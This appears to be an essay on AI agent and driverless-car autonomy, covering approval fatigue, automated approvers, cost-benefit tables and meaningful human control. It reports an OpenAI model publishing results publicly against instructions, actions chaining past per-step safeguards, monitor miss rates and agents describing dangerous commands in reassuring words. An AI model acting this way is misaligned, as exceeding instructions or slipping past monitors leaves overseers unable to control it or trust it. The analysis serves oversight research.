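Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action, while a simple program that does calculations in the background all day has a lot. A developer can therefore change an agent's autonomy in seconds without changing the model.

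An agent's level of autonomy doesn't alone determine its risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can make money after a single approval click is about as risky as one that needs no click. They also worry that Level 4 users will approve requests without thinking.

### How closely people read

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

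Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

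The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose, so the real rate may be higher. That doesn't explain why they got worse as the session went on. Their decline looks more like the inattention of drivers who supervise a reliable car.

The requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that the burden of reviewing actions contributed to 105 of them. Some requests showed a routine-looking installation command that would run a script the user could not see. The agent may also describe a dangerous command in reassuring words, so *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends showing the harness's own warning first. If a user approves a command whose effect the request hid, the people who designed the request deserve more of the blame.

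Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. They may read plans more carefully or just have more opinions about them. Letting users write their own rules may not work better. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Their own rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model.

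### Sixty requests an hour

Suppose an agent takes 60 actions an hour that might need approval, and 1 in 3,000 is dangerous and would do $1,000 of harm on average. With no approval, a dangerous action would happen about every 50 hours, and the expected harm would be $20 an hour. For someone who uses the agent 20 hours a week, the average Anthropic reports for Claude Code, that is one dangerous action about every two and a half weeks.

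Also assume that the developer's time is worth $60 an hour, that she takes 5 seconds to glance at a request and 20 seconds to read one carefully, and that the six riskiest actions each hour include 80% of the dangerous ones. For glances, the table uses the catch rates from Anthropic's test, 5% after many requests and 17% after few. For careful reading, assume that she catches 60% of the dangerous actions she sees.

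| What the agent asks about | Cost of her time per hour | Share of all dangerous actions caught | Expected harm per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, and she glances | $5.00 | 5% | $19.00 | $24.00 |
| The riskiest six, and she glances | $0.50 | 14% | $17.30 | $17.80 |
| The riskiest six, and she reads carefully | $2.00 | 48% | $10.40 | $12.40 |
| Nothing | $0 | 0% | $20.00 | $20.00 |

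On these figures, asking about everything is worse than asking about nothing, because the developer spends $5 of her time to prevent $1 of harm. Asking about everything becomes worthwhile only if a dangerous action does more than $5,000 of harm on average. That could easily be true for a database of customer records but not for a folder of test files, so the right setting depends on what the agent can reach.

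Whether the developer reads requests carefully also depends on who would be harmed. Reading six requests carefully costs her $2 and prevents $9.60 of harm. If more than about four-fifths of that harm would fall on customers, reading saves her less than the $2 it costs, so she is better off not reading. The motorway driver who counts only her own share of the risk chooses 110 km/h for the same reason.

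### An automated approver

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode, an automated check, the default for Claude Code users on its individual and team plans. A second AI model reviews risky actions before they happen. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

Like emergency braking, the check has to balance false alarms against missed dangers. Anthropic tested an earlier version that had two stages. The first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. The second stage rechecked the actions the first had flagged, which cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate after both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

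Under the assumptions in the example, the second stage is worth adding only if a needless block costs more than about 43 cents, or 26 seconds of the developer's time. Most blocks cost less than that, because the agent tries another way. But after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and involves the user. With the first stage alone, an agent taking 60 actions an hour would be needlessly blocked about five times an hour, so it would reach 20 blocks in about four hours.

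Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. At that rate, the expected harm in the example would fall to $2.20 an hour. Anthropic also examined real sessions flagged by its safety systems. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test, because users chose their own settings and those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

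Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since auto mode lets its agents work for longer without stopping. It also compares the check with a typical user, and acknowledges that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

The new default also changes who decides. A user who never opens the settings now relies on rules that Anthropic wrote, and in a company an administrator can choose the setting for everyone.

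### Experienced users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how people who joined Claude Code after 19 September 2025 supervised it as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

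Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, but these users may also be giving the agent harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions probably trusted it more from the start. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of cases), and in 17% of cases they did so because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

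Anthropic also sampled 998,481 actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes may be harder to spot. Anthropic's own model classified the actions and tended to overestimate human involvement.

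### Giving up control

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the more control users cede to an agent, the greater the risk to people. They rank agents by how much the AI model controls. At the lowest level, a program only displays the model's output. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use, and at the next level it also chooses which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code beyond limits people have set.

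Mitchell and colleagues then consider 14 values. They find that more autonomy brings both benefits and risks for some, such as efficiency, and increases the risk to safety, security and privacy. Their main reason is that safeguards cover only what people foresaw, while an agent can combine individually safe steps into something harmful. They conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, and that semi-autonomous ones offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

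The point about foresight is strong, but Mitchell and colleagues based their conclusion on a review of products, news and research, and did not measure how often agents do harm. Keeping a person involved helps only if she can judge what she is approving. Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles, and people discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems. A developer who sees only a command and the agent's description of it has no separate system to check them against.

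Anthropic's test is weak evidence against their argument. Users who stopped approving each action were apparently safer, but they handed control to a separate check that restricts the agent rather than to the agent itself, so we can infer little from the result about an agent with no restrictions.

### OpenAI's pause

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how OpenAI paused and then restored access to an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model published its results on a public website although OpenAI had told it to post them only to an internal messaging service. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results, but outsiders had already seen the method and used it in their own work. Little harm seems to have followed, but if the model had published a confidential document, OpenAI could not have undone the disclosure.

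Many safeguards judged one action at a time. OpenAI found that a series of actions could lead to something nobody would have approved, even when each step looked acceptable. Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe, where it kept discarding Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions.

During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the work and can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

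OpenAI's pause delayed its own work in order to protect people inside and outside the company. That trade-off was relatively easy because only a limited group was using the model. The next one, between caution and interrupting users, may be harder. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting them to interrupt users less. It says this doesn't weaken them, but it published no rates of missed or false alarms, so outsiders can't check.

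### No speed limit, no licence, no miles

Software agents have no agreed equivalent of a speed limit. A car's speed is a single number, and researchers know roughly how the risk of death rises with it. An agent's permission settings don't form a single scale, because a sandbox limits what the agent can damage, while manual approval limits what it can do without asking.

The levels of autonomy for software agents are not settled. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several competing scales. At Level 3 on one of them, the AI is a collaborator, while at Level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is a consultant. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' levels for assessing companies' own agents. It cites the SAE driving levels as an example of how a scale can support regulation, but no scale for agents has that standing yet.

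Agents also do not have to pass a licensing test. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body test each agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed. This is sensible in principle, but a developer might add a new tool every week and have to renew the certificate each time, whereas a car approved for Dutch roads continues to operate in the conditions it was approved for.

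Software agents also have no equivalent of crashes per mile, a measure that both Waymo's critics and its defenders can use. Anthropic can't reliably tell which of the actions it sampled belonged to the same task, and it sees only agents that use its own models. Measuring harm per action would not solve the problem, because reading a file and deleting a database would each count as one action.

An agent's actions also vary far more than a car's. A braking standard that specifies a pedestrian, a speed and a level of light can cover many of the situations that kill people. Anthropic's sample included agents that booked restaurants, retrieved patients' medical records and placed cryptocurrency trades, though some may have been simulations. No single test could cover all of them. Regulators could start with actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting customer records or sending money, and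 require companies to report how often their agents take them without permission.

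## Do ethical issues grow with autonomy?

A software agent that can delete a customer database without asking seems to raise more serious ethical issues than one that has to ask first. Many people would say the same of a driverless taxi compared with a car that only holds a set speed. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) accept part of this view, even though they argue against giving machines moral reasoning. They write in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* that robots with more autonomy are more likely to encounter morally significant situations.

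Ethical issues could grow because a system makes more trade-offs, because more harm depends on each one, or because it becomes harder to say who is responsible. These can change separately. An alcohol interlock, which stops a car from starting if there is alcohol on the driver's breath, makes one kind of decision and has almost no autonomy. But in an example from van Wynsberghe and Robbins, a woman who has been drinking at home tries to escape a violent partner, and her life may depend on whether the interlock lets her car start.

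There are five reasons to expect ethical issues to grow with autonomy. Designers make more of the decisions, systems encounter more situations that nobody foresaw, people have less time to correct mistakes, one setting controls many machines, and responsibility moves to people who were not at the scene.

### Decisions pass from the user to the designer

With ordinary cruise control, the driver chooses between 100 and 110 km/h. With a speed profile, she chooses a style and the software sets the speed. In a driverless taxi, the company decides the speed, following distance, lane and route.

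Human drivers already make most of these decisions, since they too trade time against safety. With automation, an engineer makes the trade-off in advance and has time to think, so she cannot blame a bad choice on panic as a driver can.

Some of the decisions are new to designers, though, and they tend to be the hard ones. In *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), Koopman says that engineers of safety-critical systems have traditionally designed in the easy ethical choices and often left the hard ones to a human operator. He asks whether a driver should put two wheels over the centre line to give more room to someone changing a tyre. Traffic law leaves many such choices to the driver's discretion. If the car has no driver, engineers have to decide in advance how much risk of meeting an oncoming car is worth taking to give that person another metre.

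Designers face more ethical issues as they automate more kinds of decisions, but the increase does not follow the SAE levels, as the speed limiter with no override shows.

### Situations nobody foresaw

Koopman's team tested a widely used computer vision system and found that it could miss people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests. With a little visual noise in the video, the system failed to detect them for long stretches, even when they filled much of the picture. Few testers would think to check this, because people wear such clothing to be seen.

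The system learned to recognise people by their similarity to the people in its training data. Anyone who looks different from them is therefore in more danger, including wheelchair users, who rarely appear in randomly collected videos. Such an unforeseen failure is an ethical issue as well as a technical one because it puts particular groups at greater risk.

A Level 2 car and a driverless car with the same vision system would both miss the road worker in the yellow vest, but the Level 2 driver might see him and brake. In this respect, more autonomy makes unexpected failures more dangerous but not more frequent.

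How often surprises happen depends more on where people use the system. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend restricting where people use unpredictable machines. They give the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its designers could not predict its next move, but this endangered nobody because the program could only place stones on a board. Restricting use works well for a shuttle on an enclosed track. It is harder on a freeway, which seems predictable until someone closes a lane, as Waymo found.

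Designers also don't have to foresee every situation if they make the car cautious when it is unsure. Kuipers, a computer scientist, mentions a driving-test question in which a ball rolls into the street and nobody is in sight. A good driver slows down or stops, because a child may be chasing the ball.

### Less time to correct a mistake

The time a person has to correct a system does not fall steadily as autonomy rises. It is shortest when the person has to step in without notice, which is typical of Level 2. The Xiaomi driver had about two seconds, while a Level 3 driver normally gets at least ten and a developer can often take as long as she likes.

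At Level 4 nobody has to step in, but people may still want to. The highway patrol officer who swerved in front of a Waymo car had no easier way to slow it down, whereas a human driver would probably have understood a wave.

More time does not solve every problem for the operator. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains that a computer can make decisions faster than an operator and take more into account, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If engineers automated the work because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should be good enough to overrule the computer.

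A driver can see that her car is heading for a barrier without checking its calculations. It is much harder for her to tell whether the car gives too little weight to the risk to a child who might step into the road, because on nearly every trip no child does. A supervising driver is therefore more likely to catch obvious mistakes than badly chosen weights.

### One setting, a million cars

Suppose a million cars each drive 10,000 km a year on motorways. Under the assumptions of the 20 km example, with 5 deaths per billion kilometres at 100 km/h, about 50 people a year die if all the cars drive at 100 km/h and about 73 if they all drive at 110 km/h. The table shows the effect of choosing 110 km/h, with one person in each car.

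| Effect in one year | One driver | A million cars |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 9 hours | 9 million hours |
| Expected extra deaths | About 2 in 100,000 | About 23 |
| Value of the time saved | $198 | $198 million |
| Cost of the added risk | $318 | $318 million |

If a million drivers separately chose 110, the same 23 extra people would be expected to die as when a company chose it for all of them. But a driver who makes this choice for 50 years has only about a 1 in 860 chance of causing a death by it. A company that makes it for the whole fleet can be practically certain that people will die every year because of it, although it cannot know who.

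Copying one choice across a fleet also changes how mistakes add up. If each driver tossed a coin to choose her speed, about half would drive at 110, and about 12 extra people would die. If a company tossed one coin for the whole fleet, the expected number of extra deaths would still be about 12, but the actual number would be either zero or about 23.

The company has a stronger reason than any one driver does to find out which speed is better. At 5 deaths per billion kilometres, choosing 110 does about $120 more harm than good per driver each year. At 2 deaths per billion, 110 would be the better choice. No driver would pay for a study to settle the rate, but across the company's million cars, wrongly choosing 110 would cost about $120 million a year. The company also has records from those cars, and it can correct the mistake with one software update, as Tesla did with rolling stops.

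This matters even in fleets that are not driverless, but the stakes of a single decision grow as people lose the power to override it. Suppose the maker of a million Level 2 cars sets a default speed of 110, and a quarter of the drivers keep it while the rest choose 100. The default then adds about 6 deaths a year. In a driverless fleet, it adds all 23 because nobody can change the setting.

### Responsibility moves to people who were not there

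Koopman informally defines an autonomous vehicle as one that nobody is responsible for operating in real time. If someone in the car or watching remotely can be blamed for a mistake that leads to a crash, he does not count the car as autonomous. By this definition, responsibility for an autonomous car's driving has to lie with people who were not driving or monitoring it, such as the engineers who wrote the software and the managers who released it.

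Greater autonomy can make responsibility easier to assign, as with Tesla's robotaxis. The company can pay damages but cannot go to prison, and it may still be hard to identify which employee was responsible, because one may have proposed the car's speed, another tested it and a third approved it.

Unlike a speeding driver, people who are absent also don't share the danger. Widen, a law professor who took part in the discussion with Koopman, doubted that the threat of punishment, which restrains selfish people, would affect an automated vehicle. The threat has to deter the company instead.

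It may not work well enough. Koopman warned that a company may accept a danger when a safer design would cost more than settling the lawsuits. Suppose a better sensor costs $40 a car, or $40 million for a million cars, and would prevent five deaths. If the company pays $5 million in settlements for each death, it saves $15 million by leaving the sensor out. But preventing the five deaths is worth $68.5 million at the official value of a statistical life, so the company should fit the sensor. The example is invented, but it shows how a company can manage its financial risk well and still make a bad ethical choice.

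### Is it only the designer's duty that grows?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that when a robot might hurt someone, designers should add safety features or limit where people can use it, rather than try to teach it ethics. Other machines are already made safe without moral reasoning. A lawn mower has a guard over its blades, and a lift door has a sensor that stops it from closing on people.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt a frail resident, so its trainers make sure it is gentle, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. A program called Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack. Lives depend on these calls, but the program only advises the person who answers the phone, who remains responsible. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling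 robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

Someone could take this further and argue that the ethical issues belong to designers at every level of automation. On this view, an engineer who builds a driverless car has a bigger job than one who builds cruise control, but the car itself raises no additional ethical issues.

The objection is right that the car has no duties, but none of the five reasons for growth depends on it having any. Even the Munich planner uses weights that its engineers chose. If designers have more trade-offs to get right, and more lives depend on each one, then ethical issues have grown in the sense that matters to a pedestrian, even if designers are the ones who should deal with them.

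Safety features also resolve fewer ethical questions than the mower example suggests. A blade guard has almost no downside for the user to weigh against its benefit, but slowing a car makes the trip longer. An engineer told to make the car safe must still decide whether it should pass a school at 17 mph or 13. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins themselves insist that ethics is more than safety.

A machine that only advises can still influence the decision. Corti's designers have to choose how certain the program must be before it raises an alert, which involves the same trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers as emergency braking. If a call handler came to rely on the program, she might take the absence of an alert as evidence that the caller was fine. Although she would officially be making the decision, the designers' choice of threshold would strongly influence it.

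### Are the middle levels the worst?

If people supervise machines badly, sharing control with a car may be worse than either driving it themselves or leaving the driving entirely to the car. The classic support for this view is Bainbridge's work, which cites experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

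A person who takes over suddenly also lacks recent experience of what the system has been doing. Operators who ran industrial plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see how the process was behaving. Automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

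Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, not cars. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the problems persisted in newer technology even though it had become faster and more reliable. It relied on published or reported cases, so it cannot show how common the problems are. But the Uber operator who watched her phone and the testers who approved dangerous commands both fit Bainbridge's account.

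The usual remedies may not help much either. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies her idea that a solution can make a problem worse to training, procedures and design as well as automation. For example, if a car constantly warns drivers to pay attention, they may learn to silence the warning without looking up.

Shared control also makes responsibility harder to assign, and observers may blame the driver for failures she could hardly have prevented. The table applies the earlier figures to three systems on the same motorway.

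| System | Who picks the speed | Expected extra deaths a year from one choice of 110 | Who might be responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cruise control | Driver | About 2 in 100,000 | Driver |
| A million Level 2 cars with a default of 110 | Maker, unless the driver changes it | About 6 | Driver, maker or both |
| A million driverless cars | Company | About 23 | Company |

The stakes of one choice keep rising, but responsibility is least clear in the middle.

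The middle levels are not necessarily the most dangerous. The relaxed driver in the earlier example caught 90% of the software's dangerous mistakes and missed one every 100,000 km. If the company removes her and changes nothing else, the car makes an uncorrected mistake every 10,000 km, ten times as often. Even a driver who catches only half of the mistakes halves the danger. Removing the driver makes the car safer only if the software improves enough to make up for the mistakes she was catching, or if she was causing a lot of trouble by intervening wrongly.

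A defender of full autonomy could reply that the software would have been different in a driverless car. Uber accepted a one-second delay in emergency braking partly because an operator was supposed to be watching. A company that cannot rely on a driver has to build something better before putting the car on the road. This is a good reason to hold Level 2 software to a higher standard, but not to assume that a driverless car is safer.

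Bainbridge's advice on whether to rely on a person depended on how fast a failure could develop. If it could happen within seconds and without warning, she thought the system needed a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If that was impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system. For slower failures, a person can still help if they get enough practice, for instance by controlling the process by hand for part of each shift. By this reasoning, a car that detects a barrier two seconds away should brake hard by itself, but it can reasonably leave a motorway exit two minutes away to the driver.

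The claim that shared control is the worst arrangement fits Level 2 better than Level 3, because a Level 3 car cannot rely on the driver to handle an imminent collision.

### Fewer human mistakes

Human drivers drink, text and fall asleep. If driverless cars kill fewer people, each year of delay means more deaths, and a regulator who spends that year debating how to weigh minutes against injuries may do more harm than a badly chosen weight would. Santoni de Sio (2016), in *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, a white paper for the Dutch roads authority, accepts that policymakers may have a moral obligation to promote automated driving if it reduces crashes. He adds that they have an obligation not to introduce new, unpredictable risks to life.

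Widen pointed out that the usual argument for driverless cars, that they remove human errors, does not show that crashes will fall unless we also know how often the machines make errors of their own. In 2021 he thought the companies had no reasonable basis for claiming to know this. Waymo's record has since provided some of the missing evidence, at least for the places where its cars drive.

Koopman said that driverless cars should be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers. He reasoned that the public would see each person a car killed but not the people it saved, and that real roads might be harder than test roads. Waymo's cars are only about three times safer by the insurers' figure of 68% fewer crashes. But refusing a threefold improvement would leave many people to be hurt by human drivers. A tenfold margin makes the most sense when a company has little evidence of how safe its cars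 are, and less sense once they have driven enough to provide it.

Even a large improvement in safety leaves the trade-offs in place. Suppose a company's driverless cars halve the death rate on the motorway, from 5 to 2.5 per billion kilometres at 100 km/h. A million of them would kill about 25 people a year instead of 50. If the company raised their speed to 110 km/h, they would kill about 37. The company could truthfully advertise that its cars are much safer than human drivers, even though about 12 people a year would die because it chose the higher speed.

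That choice would even be justified by the official values, because the 12 deaths count as about $159 million and the 9 million hours are still worth $198 million. As cars become safer, driving faster kills fewer people, so a company that follows the calculation will give up part of the safety gain to shorten trips. The passengers save time, while a man changing a tyre on the hard shoulder loses some of the extra safety he would have had at 100. Full autonomy can therefore reduce the total harm without settling who should benefit from the reduction.

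### Meaningful human control

If more autonomy moves decisions away from the people on the road, one response is to specify what kind of control somebody must keep. Meaningful human control is an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners wanted people, not computers, to control decisions about lethal force and be responsible for them. Article 36 (2021), one of the groups that promoted the phrase, acknowledged that the word "meaningful" mainly showed that the concept still needed a shared definition.

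In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define meaningful human control. They argued that a person's presence is not enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little. Presence may not be necessary either, because a person can control an outcome from far away or long beforehand. They proposed two conditions and held that a system must meet both.

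The first is *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that it would act differently if those were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a car might slow down outside schools only because its training videos showed yellow buses there, and it would then fail to slow down on a day when there were no buses.

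The other condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person who helps design or use the system be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect people. That person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible. Philosophers similarly trace a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash back to her decision to drink before driving, even if she was too drunk to control the car. In the same way, an engineer may be responsible for a crash that happens years after she chose a setting.

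The tracing condition shows how responsibility can disappear even when everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it. The same gap can arise with driver assistance. A carmaker's engineers may know how badly its cameras cope with glare but consider the driver responsible, while the driver accepts responsibility but believes the cameras work well in glare. To close such gaps, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend better training and licensing, and studying what drivers can do before expecting it of them.

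Control in this sense need not fall as autonomy rises. A driverless taxi on a well-understood route, run by people who know its limits and accept responsibility for it, could be under better human control than a Level 2 car whose driver misunderstands it. Designers can also change the road instead of the car, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest a separate lane for vehicles that cannot deal safely with cyclists. In his earlier white paper, though, Santoni de Sio thought combining full automation with meaningful control might be difficult given the technology and law of 2016.

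The proposal leaves important questions open, as its authors partly admit. Their definition of tracking does not say whose reasons the system should respond to. A passenger wants to arrive sooner, a taxi company wants to fit in more trips, and a parent outside the school wants the car to go slowly. For driving, they suggest that a car should follow traffic law and some unwritten conventions of the road. But the law allows both 100 and 110 km/h on the motorway, and the usual convention may be to exceed the limit. They also let the required responsiveness depend on the setting, so somebody still has to decide how often a car may fail to respond to a child. And the person who satisfies the tracing condition may be an engineer in another country, so people beside the road may have no say.

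Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, challenges a stricter version of the idea, arguing that it is permissible for the military to use some weapons that select and attack targets without human input or oversight at the time. If he is right, meaningful control does not always require someone to watch. This does little to weaken Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, which never required live supervision, but it counts against rules that treat a person monitoring a screen as sufficient protection.

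For the fleet at 110 km/h, tracing would require that someone at the company can understand that the setting causes about 23 deaths a year and that the public may hold them responsible. If the cars had learned their speed from recordings of human drivers, perhaps nobody would have worked out that figure. A company could fix that by testing the cars and putting a named person in charge of the result.

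Even then the setting could be wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it. A taxi company could likewise know about the 23 deaths, accept responsibility for them and still choose 110 because its cars would complete more trips.
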